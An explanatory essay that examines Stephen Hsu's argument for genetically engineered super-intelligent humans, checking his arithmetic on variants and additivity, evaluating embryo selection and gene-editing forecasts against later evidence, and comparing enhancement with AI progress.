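# Stephen Hsu's "Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming": Genetic Enhancement as a Path to Superintelligence

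## What did Hsu argue, and does his arithmetic hold?

*Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* is an essay by the physicist Stephen Hsu, published in the science magazine Nautilus in October 2014. Hsu claimed that a person who combined the best of the DNA differences already present in the human population would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He put that person at about 100 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread in a population, and one SD is 15 points on the IQ scale, where the average is 100. This is the basis for the essay's headline figure of IQs "of order 1,000".

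Hsu came to genetics from theoretical physics, which he taught at Yale and the University of Oregon after receiving his doctorate in 1991. He was a vice-president of Michigan State University from 2012 to 2020. The falling price of reading DNA drew him to genomics, according to Palladium's *Political Academia With Stephen Hsu* (2022). When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for *Stephen Hsu on Cognitive Genomics* (2013), he was advising BGI, a Chinese genomics institute, and belonged to its Cognitive Genomics Lab. He later co-founded Genomic Prediction, a company that tests IVF embryos.

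The BGI lab collected DNA from more than 2,000 highly gifted people. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Q&A George Church on Genomics of Cognitive Enhancement* (2024), the geneticist George Church said of such studies that "they tended to come up with very little". This is unsurprising, since Hsu himself calculated that such work needed about a million people. But his essay's argument depends on a count of variants and on what follows if their effects add up, rather than on finding the genes of geniuses.

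### From small effects to a large number

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise these positive correlations in a single number, the general factor or g, which IQ tests estimate. An IQ score measures a person's distance from the average of a tested population, so the scale can be calibrated only where there are people to test. If IQ follows a bell curve, the highest among the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived would be about 200, or 6.7 standard deviations above the average. Nobody has an IQ anywhere near 1,000, and Hsu concedes that scores may have no meaning at that level. He claims only that a person at that level would outdo everyone in history.

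He made the technical case in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), a set of informal lecture notes. The notes start from heritability, the share of a trait's variation in a given population and environment that is associated with genetic differences. Hsu puts the heritability of adult g at half or more among people raised in good conditions, and lower where poverty or lack of schooling holds some people back.

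Hsu next infers that the ordinary spread of cognitive ability comes from thousands of variants (alternative forms of DNA at a given place in the genome), each with a small effect, which makes the trait polygenic. By 2014 a consortium had searched the DNA of more than 100,000 people and found only a handful of variants that correlated with cognitive ability. The largest effect was under one IQ point. A variant worth ten points would have shown up in a far smaller sample. Later searches support his inference. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates*, from November 2025, lists 3,842 places in the genome with a statistically significant link to cognitive abilities.

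Hsu narrowed "thousands" to 10,000 by comparing pairs of people, using DNA data and test scores from several thousand individuals. He counted the places where each pair's DNA differed and found that the count grew by about 40 for each SD between their scores. In his model that number equals √(pN), where N is the number of variants that affect the trait and p is the minor allele frequency, or how common the rarer form of a variant is. If p is between 0.1 and 0.2, N is roughly 10,000.

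The measurement was very weak. Any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 places, give or take 1,500, and Hsu was looking for a shift of 40. Averaging over many pairs reduced the noise to between 50 and 100, which is still larger than the shift. Hsu acknowledges this and treats 10,000 as close to an upper limit on N, because a much larger N would have been visible above the noise.

The number has held up. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure*, estimated that about 11,000 variants influence cognitive ability. They used MiXeR, a statistical tool that estimates how many variants influence a trait from the pattern of all measured effects, including those too weak to identify one by one. Height looks similar. Van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With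 the MiXeR Toolset*, cite a study of 5.4 million people in which 9,683 variants accounted for all the heritability due to common variants.

Hsu also argues that the effects of variants are additive, meaning that each variant does the same thing whatever the others are, so the effects can simply be summed. Identical twins reared apart have IQs that correlate at 0.77, while ordinary siblings reared apart, who share half as much DNA, correlate at 0.38. A sum of independent effects would predict this halving. Cattle breeders also forecast milk yield successfully with purely additive models. Hsu further cites a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, that the speed of a population's response to selection depends on its additive variation. Sexual reproduction reshuffles the genome every generation and breaks up combinations of variants that work only together, but a variant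 that helps on its own keeps its benefit.

Hsu's argument does not require the brain to be simple. In *Genius (Nautilus Magazine)* (2014), a post on his blog Infoproc, he addressed a distinction that readers kept missing. Many genes interact in building a brain, but it does not follow that these interactions cause the differences between two people's brains. Across many species and traits, differences between individuals mostly do not come from gene interactions.

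In the final step, Hsu treats genetic variants like coin tosses. If each of a person's 10,000 variants is favourable or unfavourable at random, the number of favourable variants across people follows a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of variants. Hsu takes √10,000 = 100 favourable variants as one standard deviation (SD), so someone with all 10,000 would be 10,000/100 = 100 SD above average.

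### The same sum with the paper's own frequencies

Hsu leaves the allele frequency out of that last step "for simplicity", but it matters. At a frequency of ½, his answer happens to be unchanged. One SD is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50 variants, not 100, but the average person already has half of the favourable variants and can gain only 5,000 more, which is again 5,000/50 = 100 SDs.

Hsu does not think the coin is fair, though. His own data suggested that the rarer form of a variant usually lowers the trait. When a fraction p of the N variants in an average person is unfavourable, the room for improvement in SDs is

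pN / √(Np(1 − p)) = √(Np / (1 − p)).

Hsu works through a toy case in which p is 0.1. The average person then carries 1,000 unfavourable variants and one SD is 30 variants, so a person with no unfavourable variants would be 33 SD above average.

These are genetic SDs, which measure only the variation that comes from genes. IQ scores also vary for other reasons. At a heritability of 0.5, a genetic SD is √0.5, or 0.71, of an SD of measured IQ, so 33 genetic SDs equal about 24 SDs of measured IQ, an IQ of roughly 450. At a heritability of 0.8, the top of the range Hsu accepts, they would equal 30 SDs.

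| Frequency of the unfavourable form (p) | Unfavourable variants in an average person | Variants per genetic SD | Room, in genetic SD | Room, in SD of measured IQ (heritability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 71 |
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | 33 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 7 |

Two refinements to the toy case nearly cancel. The toy case ignores that people carry two copies of most of their DNA, and counting both multiplies the room for improvement by √2. It also gives every variant the same effect. Real effects are unequal, and if they follow a bell curve, the room shrinks by about a fifth.

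A bigger uncertainty is whether the rare forms are mostly harmful. If they were helpful as often as harmful, most people would lack thousands of rare favourable variants, and at p = 0.1 the room for improvement would grow to 167 genetic SD. Hsu's evidence against this is that pairs of below-average people differed at more places than pairs of above-average people, in the same noisy data. The figure of 100 is therefore one value in a range from about ten to well over a hundred, and the paper's own assumptions point to the lower part of that range. In a later, shorter version of the argument, *this is for pz meyers* (2016), also on his blog, Hsu put unfavourable variants at frequencies of "10% or more" and promised only "many" SDs.

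Even the lowest row of the table would matter a great deal, because seven SD of measured IQ is at or above the highest level in the historical record.

### Does the line stay straight?

All these calculations assume that the thousandth favourable variant adds as much as the first. The evidence for additivity comes from people within a few SD of each other. In the toy case, the average person carries 1,000 unfavourable variants, someone about 3 SD above average carries 900, and the maximal genome carries none.

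A bend in the line too small to see at the first distance would be decisive at the second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person whose variants sum to x genetic SD above average really gains x − 0.03x². At 3 SD the shortfall is about a quarter of an SD, or about three IQ points. The bend would account for less than 0.2% of the genetic variation in the population, too little for any twin study to detect. Yet the gain would peak at about 8 SD, in a person whose variants sum to 17 SD, and would fall to zero in a person whose variants sum to 33 SD.

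One of Hsu's own reasons for expecting additivity strengthens this worry. If two variants each have a rare form with a frequency of 0.1, both rare forms occur together in only one case in a hundred, so an interaction between them hardly affects comparisons between ordinary people. Hsu notes that this holds even if the underlying biology is full of interactions, so additivity among ordinary people doesn't show that interactions are absent. The average person's 1,000 unfavourable variants form about half a million pairs, and a maximal genome would change every pair at once.

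*Estimating directional epistasis* describes how selection makes faster progress than a simple sum of gene effects predicts when interactions between genes mostly reinforce each other, and slower progress when they work against each other. We don't know which holds for intelligence at 20 or 30 SD above the mean, because no such person exists.

The best evidence that the relationship can stay linear over a long range comes from farm breeding, and Hsu is right to rely on it heavily. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month and farm hens almost one a day. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, have grown more than fourfold since 1957. The longest experiment is on maize in Illinois, where breeders have selected for oil content for over 100 generations. The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, put the resulting difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains at 32 times the original SD.

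That 32 is the gap between two strains bred in opposite directions. Each strain moved less than that from the starting point, so the essay's claim that breeding has changed some populations "by as much as 30 standard deviations" is too high if it is based on maize. Still, the details support Hsu's argument. The low-oil lines stopped responding to selection only when they had almost no oil left to lose, and the high-oil lines were still responding, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. When researchers crossed the two strains at generation 70, they traced the difference to at least 50 regions of the genome, each accounting for no more than 2% of it, which is the pattern expected from many small additive effects.

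The maize gains came over many generations, so they don't show that a similar shift is possible in a single jump. Each generation of plants had to grow and set seed, which eliminated combinations that failed, and new mutations may have supplied part of the later progress. Changing 1,000 variants in one embryo would involve no such filter. The breeding record makes a shift of ten SD or so believable for a polygenic trait, but it doesn't support a shift of 33 SD.

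Hsu has made a similar concession about lifespan. In August 2022, he was asked on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, then called The Lunar Society, how far genetics could extend human life. He said that nonlinear effects "will start to play a role at some point" and that the true limit was hard to estimate. The limit for intelligence is hard to estimate for the same reason.

### Side effects

The objection that has drawn the most attention concerns pleiotropy, the influence of one variant on several traits. PZ Myers, a biologist who blogs at Freethought Blogs, used an analogy to car design in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). A novice designer who wants speed picks the option for each part that makes the car faster, and ends up with seats, steering and safety features that nobody would want. Myers wrote that humans have more dimensions than cars and that Hsu was reducing them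 to one.

Myers confused variants with genes when he read 10,000 variants as "half the human genome". As Hsu pointed out in his reply, there are about 20,000 protein-coding genes but many millions of places where people's DNA can differ. In *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander also found Myers' piece full of errors, though he thought the car analogy was its strongest point.

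The first of Hsu's two answers is that different traits use largely different variants. His group built genetic predictors for some 20 diseases and found only modest overlap in the stretches of DNA they drew on. The group's 2021 paper, *From Genotype to Phenotype*, describes the regions behind different disease risks as "largely disjoint" and states that intuitions about strong pleiotropy "are likely wrong". On Patel's podcast, Hsu roughly estimated that there is room for about 1,000 traits to vary independently, because two people differ at a few million places in their DNA and a typical trait involves perhaps 1,000 of them.

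His other answer doesn't depend on the first. There are 10,000 or more variants to choose from, so if one cluster raises intelligence but also causes autism, an engineer can leave it alone and use another. "I will just drive around it," he told Patel. He cited historical geniuses who were otherwise healthy and normal as proof that high intelligence can occur without such disorders.

Many geneticists evidently disagree, by Hsu's own account. In *The Future of Intelligence*, a 2023 interview in The Latecomer, he called pleiotropy the most overblown concern among specialists and said that the typical geneticist overestimates it.

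Recent work on the mind goes against Hsu on the factual point. Van der Meer and colleagues report that most variants that affect one psychiatric disorder or mental trait also affect another. Schizophrenia and depression share about 9,600 variants, nearly all of those that influence either. Xia and colleagues looked for variants that affect cognitive ability but not socioeconomic status (education, income, occupation and neighbourhood) and found about 200 out of 11,000. *Deciphering cell type-specific causal genetic effects on brain imaging-derived phenotypes and disorders* (June 2026) found that the genes behind behavioural and cognitive traits overlapped significantly with those behind psychiatric disorders, neurological disorders and brain structure.

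The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Hsu compared predictors for diseases, many of them bodily, and these predictors pick out the variants with the clearest signal. MiXeR also counts variants with weak effects. Researchers using it find less overlap among bodily illnesses, and less between mental traits and height. Hsu's view that traits depend on separate genetic variants may be roughly right for diabetes and heart disease, but it is wrong for the brain, the subject of his essay.

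However, a variant that affects two traits does not necessarily improve one at the expense of the other. Of the variants that affect both schizophrenia and depression, 63% shift the two risks in the same direction and the rest shift them in opposite directions. Much of the overlap with socioeconomic status may arise because cognitive ability helps people get through school and into better-paid work. *Genetic overlap between multi-site chronic pain and cognition* (2025) found 26 new places in the genome that affect both pain and intelligence. At most of them, a variant that raises intelligence tends to lower the risk of pain.

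So an engineer could still, in principle, avoid variants with harmful side effects, but each one left alone would reduce the total gain, because the maximal figure assumes that every variant is used. If only a fifth of the average person's 1,000 unfavourable variants were safe to change, the toy case would still yield 6.7 genetic SD, or about 70 IQ points. Identifying that fifth would be hard, because it would require a reliable estimate of what each variant does to every other trait that matters, including traits nobody has thought to measure. The healthy geniuses are little help here, because they show only that side effects are avoidable out to perhaps 6 SD.

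### Why has evolution not done it already?

Myers also asked why, if more intelligence is such an advantage, 100,000 years of human evolution haven't produced super-brains yet. He suggested that a Cro-Magnon baby raised today would probably grow up to play video games and work at an investment bank.

Chance partly explains why no maximal human has been born. With 10,000 variants and an unfavourable frequency of 0.1, the odds that a random genome has no unfavourable variants are about one in 10 to the power 458. Such a genome would be extremely unlikely to appear even in a hundred billion births, so its absence is no evidence that a maximal human is impossible.

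Selection could still have raised average intelligence without producing any prodigies, but Hsu told Patel that there had not been enough time. Selection acts on thousands of dimensions at once, the advantage in any one is slight, and farming changed the environment within the last 10,000 years. He said that a gift for matrix algebra may not have helped anyone raise more children then and may not now.

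This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his paper, in which Hsu explains the rarity of unfavourable variants by assuming that selection favoured intelligence over millions of years. The stronger that selection was, the rarer the variants should be and the less room remains for improvement. At a frequency of 0.01, the table above gives 10 genetic SD, not 33. Weak selection would leave plenty of room, but Myers can fairly ask what kept it weak, and one candidate is the side effects he was warning about. Hsu needs selection strong enough to make the harmful variants uncommon but too weak to remove them. A frequency of 10% would fit that, but the evidence for it is the same small sample in which the noise exceeded the signal.

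## How much can embryo selection and gene editing raise intelligence?

Hsu's long-term forecast was a genome 100 SD above average. He also made nearer-term predictions about embryo selection, with numbers and rough dates, and enough time has passed to check them. In embryo selection, parents having IVF choose which embryo to implant by its polygenic scores. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of a person's or embryo's genetic variants.

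In his 2014 notes, Hsu expected that DNA data and test scores from about a million people would be enough to predict cognitive ability well, for example with a score that explains 60 or 70% of the variance between people. He thought researchers might have the data within a decade. In Nautilus, he wrote that parents choosing among ten embryos could then gain "15 or more IQ points". For typical parents, he wrote, this might be the difference between a child who struggles in school and one who completes a good college degree.

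The decade ended in 2024. The best polygenic scores now explain a little under 20% of the variance in intelligence, and choosing among ten embryos would raise IQ by about 7 points.

### Where the million came from

Hsu took his sample size from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics for problems with more unknowns than measurements. A cheap DNA test reads about a million places in the genome, and a predictor needs a weight for each. With fewer people than places, endless sets of weights fit the data equally well. The problem becomes solvable if most of the true weights are zero. The algorithm then looks for the weights that minimise

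prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights),

where λ sets the price of using a weight. Since every nonzero weight costs something, a variant receives one only if it improves the prediction enough to cover the cost. This also stops the algorithm from counting one effect several times over when people inherit a cluster of neighbouring variants together.

The number of people needed to find the variants that affect a trait is roughly C × s × log p, where s is the number of those variants, p is the number of places tested in the genome, and C is a constant. From simulations with human DNA, Hsu and his colleagues put C × log p at about 30 for a trait with a heritability of 0.5. For 10,000 variants, that gives 300,000 people. Hsu's figure of a million is more cautious and allows 100 people per variant. The algorithm finds little until the sample reaches the threshold, then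 finds most of the variants at once.

Height was the first test. Hsu told Patel that his group obtained half a million genomes around 2017 and that prediction improved sharply at the sample size expected from the mathematics. This is his own account, but the resulting predictor was a real advance. *Accurate Genomic Prediction of Human Height* (2018), by Lello, Hsu and colleagues, reported that it explained about 40% of the variance in height.

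However, 40% is well short of 60 or 70%, and more data has barely helped. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022), Yengo and colleagues used data from 5.4 million people but explained only 40 to 45% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Cheap DNA tests mostly capture common variants, which account for only part of a trait's heritability.

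Predictions of intelligence from common variants have a similar ceiling. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, pooled the available estimates and found that these variants could explain about 33% of the variance in existing test scores, or 44% with better tests. So Hsu's 60 or 70% was probably out of reach with this kind of data, however many people took part.

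Going further requires rare variants, which researchers can find by reading the whole genome. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein et al., 2025) analyzed whole genomes from about 350,000 people for 34 traits. On average, the measured variants accounted for 88% of the heritability implied by family studies, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. This average may not hold for intelligence, but it suggests that much of the genetic signal Hsu was counting on exists. However, each rare variant occurs in few people, so estimating its effect takes a very large sample.

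### The missing test scores

Hsu explains the shortfall differently. He told Patel in 2022 that a huge amount of genomic data had no cognitive test scores attached because researchers feared the controversy. He thought a 12-minute test would have been enough, and that testing one or two million people would give a predictor with an error of about ten IQ points.

His critics agree about the shortage. Emily Merchant, a historian of science, told a magazine at UC Davis that too few people had both given DNA and taken an intelligence test, so researchers studied years of education instead. The latest genetic score for education explains about 15% of the variance in the population but only about 5% between siblings, who grow up with the same parents and family income. Education is a poor substitute because much of what its score captures is family background, which doesn't help a couple choose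 between their embryos. Hsu's group found the same problem in 20,000 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their education predictor lost far more accuracy between siblings than their predictor of g did.

IQ data are still scarce. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates of embryo editing, estimates that the gain from editing would more than double if even one of the dozen or so large biobanks collected more IQ scores. Hsu is right that the data are missing, but he gives no evidence that fear is the reason. Better data would have brought polygenic scores closer to the ceiling for common variants, but not as far as he forecast.

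Companies now report the highest figures. Herasight sells embryo scores, and its score for intelligence explains 16% of the variance in cognitive ability in UK Biobank, according to Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*. Correcting for the unreliability of short tests raises this to about 20%. The score's effect is about 90% as strong between siblings, so little of it comes from family background. Nucleus Genomics tested its model on about 40,000 siblings and reports 19%, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

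Both companies profit from high numbers, and polygenic scores this predictive would be unusual. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, published in The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev cites a study of 813 traits in which the average polygenic score explained 1.6% of the variance, while age, sex and fine-scale ancestry explained 7.5%. Polygenic scores explained more than 20% for only a handful of traits, such as height and hair colour.

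The scores also work less well outside the population that supplied the data, which is almost entirely of Western European ancestry, as Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* points out. Among Black Americans, Herasight's score has 64% of the effect it has among people of European ancestry. Variance explained is proportional to the square of the effect, so the score explains about 41% as much variance.

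This is partly because most variants in a score are tags. A causal variant affects the trait, while a tag tends to be inherited with a causal variant because people inherit DNA in long chunks. Which variants are inherited together depends on a population's history, so a tag that helps predict a trait in Britain may not do so in South Asia. Hsu's group assumes that the causal variants are the same everywhere and is looking for those that stand out in every population. Hsu told Patel that nobody yet knows whether the assumption is true.

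### What a score is worth in IQ points

If parents implant the embryo with the highest score, their expected gain over a random embryo is

15 × i(n) × √(R²/2).

Here R² is the variance explained, free of family confounding, and 15 converts SDs into IQ points. The formula divides by 2 because one couple's embryos have only half the genetic variance of the population, as Gusev stresses in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The term i(n) is the number of SDs the best of n embryos scores above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

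With an R² of 0.10, the gain from ten embryos is 15 × 1.54 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | i(n) | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11 | 15 | 28 |

The predictor Hsu forecast would thus give about 13 points, not 15. To give 15 points from ten embryos, a predictor would need an R² of about 0.84. The highest heritability Hsu accepts is 0.8, so even a perfect genetic predictor would fall slightly short.

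The formula also overestimates the gain from embryo selection. It assumes random mating, but people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which leaves less variation among their embryos. It also assumes that every embryo could become a child, although many fail to implant. Even getting ten usable embryos is a good result. Hsu told Patel that a typical IVF patient produces five to twenty eggs, and not every egg becomes an embryo.

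Parents also care about things other than IQ. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most of them do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

Estimates of the gain from embryo selection differ mainly because they refer to different quantities. Branwen calculates that selecting among ten embryos would gain 9 IQ points if a predictor captured the full effect of common variants, but about 3 with the best polygenic score of 2016. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates a gain of 6 to 9 points with Herasight's predictor, and Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, reports a claim of up to 9 from one of the company's scientists. With a predictor that explains 20% of the variance in intelligence (an R² of 0.20), a couple would need about six embryos to gain 6 points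 and about twenty to gain 9.

Nucleus's figure of 14.3 points for ten embryos is the expected gap between the embryos with the highest and lowest scores, as Radar Digital explains. The gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points. The formula confirms this reading, giving a gain of 7.1 points and a gap of 14.2 with an R² of 0.19. It also reproduces the company's gap of 10.8 points for five embryos. The relevant figure is the gain of about 7 points, because without the scores no parent would deliberately implant the lowest-scoring embryo.

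These figures are averages, and chance still has a large effect. Gusev disputes a claim that embryo screening almost entirely removes luck from inheritance. In Hsu's table, the IQs of siblings raised together correlate at 0.47, which implies that their scores vary around the family average with an SD of about 11 points. A child chosen from ten embryos with an R² of 0.20 would outscore a randomly conceived sibling only about 70% of the time.

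In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). No company has yet measured the IQs of children born after embryo selection, so every figure here, including the formula's, is a projection from adults who never went through it.

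### More embryos, or more generations

Choosing among more embryos can produce a larger gain from the same score. In vitro gametogenesis would turn ordinary body cells into stem cells and then into eggs or sperm, so a woman's ovaries would no longer limit the number of eggs. Biologists have bred mice from such eggs. The technique is still a goal in people, and Anomaly treats it as a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*.

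The returns diminish quickly, though. At an R² of 0.20, selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds less than 5 IQ points, and reaching Hsu's 15 points would take between 500 and 1,000 embryos.

Iterated embryo selection avoids this by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would pick the highest-scoring embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Only the last generation would produce a child. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains by assuming that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos have an SD of 7.5 points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.5. Choosing one embryo in ten would then add 11.5 points, one in a hundred 18.8, and one in a thousand 24.3. Five generations of choosing one in ten would add up to 65 points, and ten generations up to 130.

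Repeated rounds of selection can raise intelligence more than a single round because each round of breeding combines favourable variants from different embryos. A single round is limited to the combinations that two parents happen to produce, and very good ones are extremely rare.

With today's scores, the upper limit for five generations would be nearer 40 points, and the true gain would probably be lower. Each generation reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some tags from the causal variants they stand for, so the score becomes less accurate. Selection also favours embryos whose scores are too high by mistake. Maize breeders could measure the oil in every generation, but with embryos nobody would know whether the score still predicted intelligence until the final child was old enough to take a test. The method also requires growing human eggs and sperm from stem cells repeatedly and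 without damage, but cells in culture pick up mutations.

### Editing many variants at once

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. It is attractive because its gains grow in proportion to the number of edits, as Branwen argues in *Embryo editing*. With selection, each additional IQ point requires a larger increase in the number of embryos than the one before. Editing requires only enough embryos to expect a birth, and it can add variants that neither parent carries.

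*How to Make Superbabies* claims that 300 edits, guided by a million genomes with matching IQ scores, could produce a person with a greater predisposition to genius than anyone in history. Hsu's toy model implies a similar gain. At 30 variants per genetic SD, 300 edits would add 10 genetic SD, or about 7 SD of measured IQ at a heritability of 0.5. Results from animal and plant breeding make a gain of this size believable, if all 300 edits are the right ones.

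That condition is hard to meet. A tag is good enough for selection, because the chosen embryo carries the whole chunk of DNA, including the causal variant. But an editor who changes only the tag leaves the causal variant unchanged. In The Latecomer, Hsu said that the causal variant may be one or two places along from the one in the predictor, and that telling them apart is an unsolved problem that will need a lot of data. If four neighbouring variants are equally likely to be the cause, an edit to one of them has a one-in-four chance of doing any good, but carries the risks of editing either way.

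The standard tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen sequence and relies on the cell to repair the cut. It sometimes cuts at a similar sequence elsewhere. Even when it cuts in the right place, the repair can delete a stretch of DNA, and embryo cells can lose a whole chromosome. If the edit happens after the embryo has begun to divide, only some of its cells carry it. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, targeted a single gene, and his own data showed signs of this problem. Newer tools change single DNA letters without cutting both strands, which lowers the risk of large deletions, but they still make unintended changes.

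Small risks add up over hundreds of edits. If each edit had an independent 1% chance of causing serious damage, only about 5% of embryos would have no serious damage after 300 edits. At 0.1% per edit, about 74% would have none. A biopsy cannot confirm that a particular embryo is undamaged, because the few cells it removes may differ from the rest.

Hsu told Patel in 2022 that he was "pretty confident" that in about ten years, editing tools would be ready to make many changes at once. Anomaly, whose company sells embryo selection, also thinks such editing is years away.

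The most prominent scientific case for editing many variants concerns disease. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (Nature, 2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues modelled such edits and found that changing a fairly small number of variants could, in theory, greatly reduce a person's risk of Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and depression. They called the technology speculative but expected it to become feasible within three decades.

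Their result does not carry over easily to intelligence. Some diseases have variants with large effects, such as the form of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. A disease also appears only when many risks together pass a threshold, so moderately lowering the combined risk can prevent most cases. Intelligence has no such threshold, and its variants have such small effects that ten edits might add only a few points.

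In a reply to the modelling in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing even against disease "unsafe and unproven". The predicted benefits depend on knowing which variants are causal, what else those variants do and how they act when editing combines them in one person. All three are harder to establish for intelligence, because more variants are involved and their effects are smaller.

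## Is genetic enhancement a rival to AI or a complement?

Hsu compared genetic enhancement with AI in *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, which Nautilus published in August 2015. His 2014 essay for the magazine had not made the comparison. In the later essay, he asked which would have the greater impact in 2050 and answered "yes", because he expected each to speed up the other.

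His first premise was that intelligent programs are very hard to find. He wrote that people underestimate the difficulty because they see intelligent creatures all around them. He described AI research as a search through an effectively infinite space of possible programs. Evolution solved its version of the problem by brute force, with trillions of organisms over billions of years, and nobody knew a shortcut to the tiny fraction of programs that would think. Experts in a recent poll expected human-level machines around 2050 and superhuman ones less than 30 years later, but Hsu thought they were probably overconfident.

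He also argued that AI research was testing the limits of human intelligence. Neural networks, layers of simulated neurons that learn from examples, had just overtaken people at tasks such as recognising images, but building them was still a "black art". A researcher might get lucky with a design, Hsu wrote, but it was "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension", and that comprehension might be beyond anyone alive. He reasoned that since a handful of people like Alan Turing and John von Neumann had led the computer revolution, people cleverer than either should speed up the next one.

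Hsu envisioned a feedback loop in which smarter people would invent better machine learning, which would get more out of genomic data, which would help produce still smarter people. He expected enhanced humans to be "the driver of change over the next 100 years, but perhaps eventually surpassed". He thought ordinary people would lose track of what was going on and accept machine intelligence as everyday magic, much as they now accept a flat-screen TV.

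One half of this loop is very slow. A better algorithm can improve a genetic predictor within months, but a child selected with that predictor needs 20 years or more to become a researcher. Predicting intelligence has also been limited more by a shortage of IQ scores than by algorithms. Hsu thought that by 2050 the engineering of exceptional people would "likely have begun", so the first of them might still be children when the polled experts expected human-level AI. Enhanced people could drive a century of change only if human-level AI arrived decades later than the experts expected.

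The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines have far more ultimate potential than enhanced humans, because software can be copied, edited and given more hardware. In an article for The Conversation that September, he called enhancing people first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence, but he did not expect it to help humanity keep up. He wrote that the limits of machine hardware "far exceed those of a biological cortex however far enhanced", and that enhancing people would lead to machines overtaking them sooner. He saw the benefit as having more competent people in charge when that happened.

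Hsu and Bostrom both saw enhancement as a complement to AI, but they disagreed about how long the enhanced people would matter. How long they would matter depends largely on whether Hsu was right about comprehension.

### Progress without comprehension

Hsu was right that neural networks are hard to understand, but they improved anyway. Over the next decade, developers trained larger networks on more data with more computing power, and got better results fairly reliably. Training automates the search that worried Hsu. An algorithm adjusts billions of connections in small steps, each slightly reducing the network's errors, so nobody has to know in advance what an intelligent program looks like.

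In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, as reported in the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Exceptional mathematicians had failed at the problem for generations before an unenhanced mathematician solved it with a machine whose workings nobody fully understands.

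Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety before turning to human enhancement, defends a premise close to Hsu's. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for enhancement to matter, he argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying the products of human thought. They are skilled where there is plenty of human work to learn from, but much weaker at forming good new concepts. On this view, artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with at least the full range of human reasoning, may still need ideas that nobody has had.

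The Riemann proof is a difficult case for Hsu because there was no human proof to copy, though Claude could draw on more than 160 years of related work. AI research may still need new human ideas, as he believes, but unenhanced people have been supplying them quickly enough.

In 2015 Hsu gave enhanced humans the leading role over the coming century, but his view has since shifted. Talking to The Latecomer after the release of GPT-4, he agreed that "AI progress may outstrip progress in genomics" and found it very plausible that within a century people would hand almost all of science to artificial minds. He said that working with language models every day had changed his expectations.

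Hsu has continued to discuss genetic enhancement and AI together, for instance in *Superhumans and the Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), an interview on the podcast Hidden Forces. The first 2026 episode of his own podcast, Manifold, was *Polygenics and Machine SuperIntelligence*, which covers embryo screening in its first half and AI at the frontier of mathematics and physics in its second.

### Enhancement as a response to AI risk

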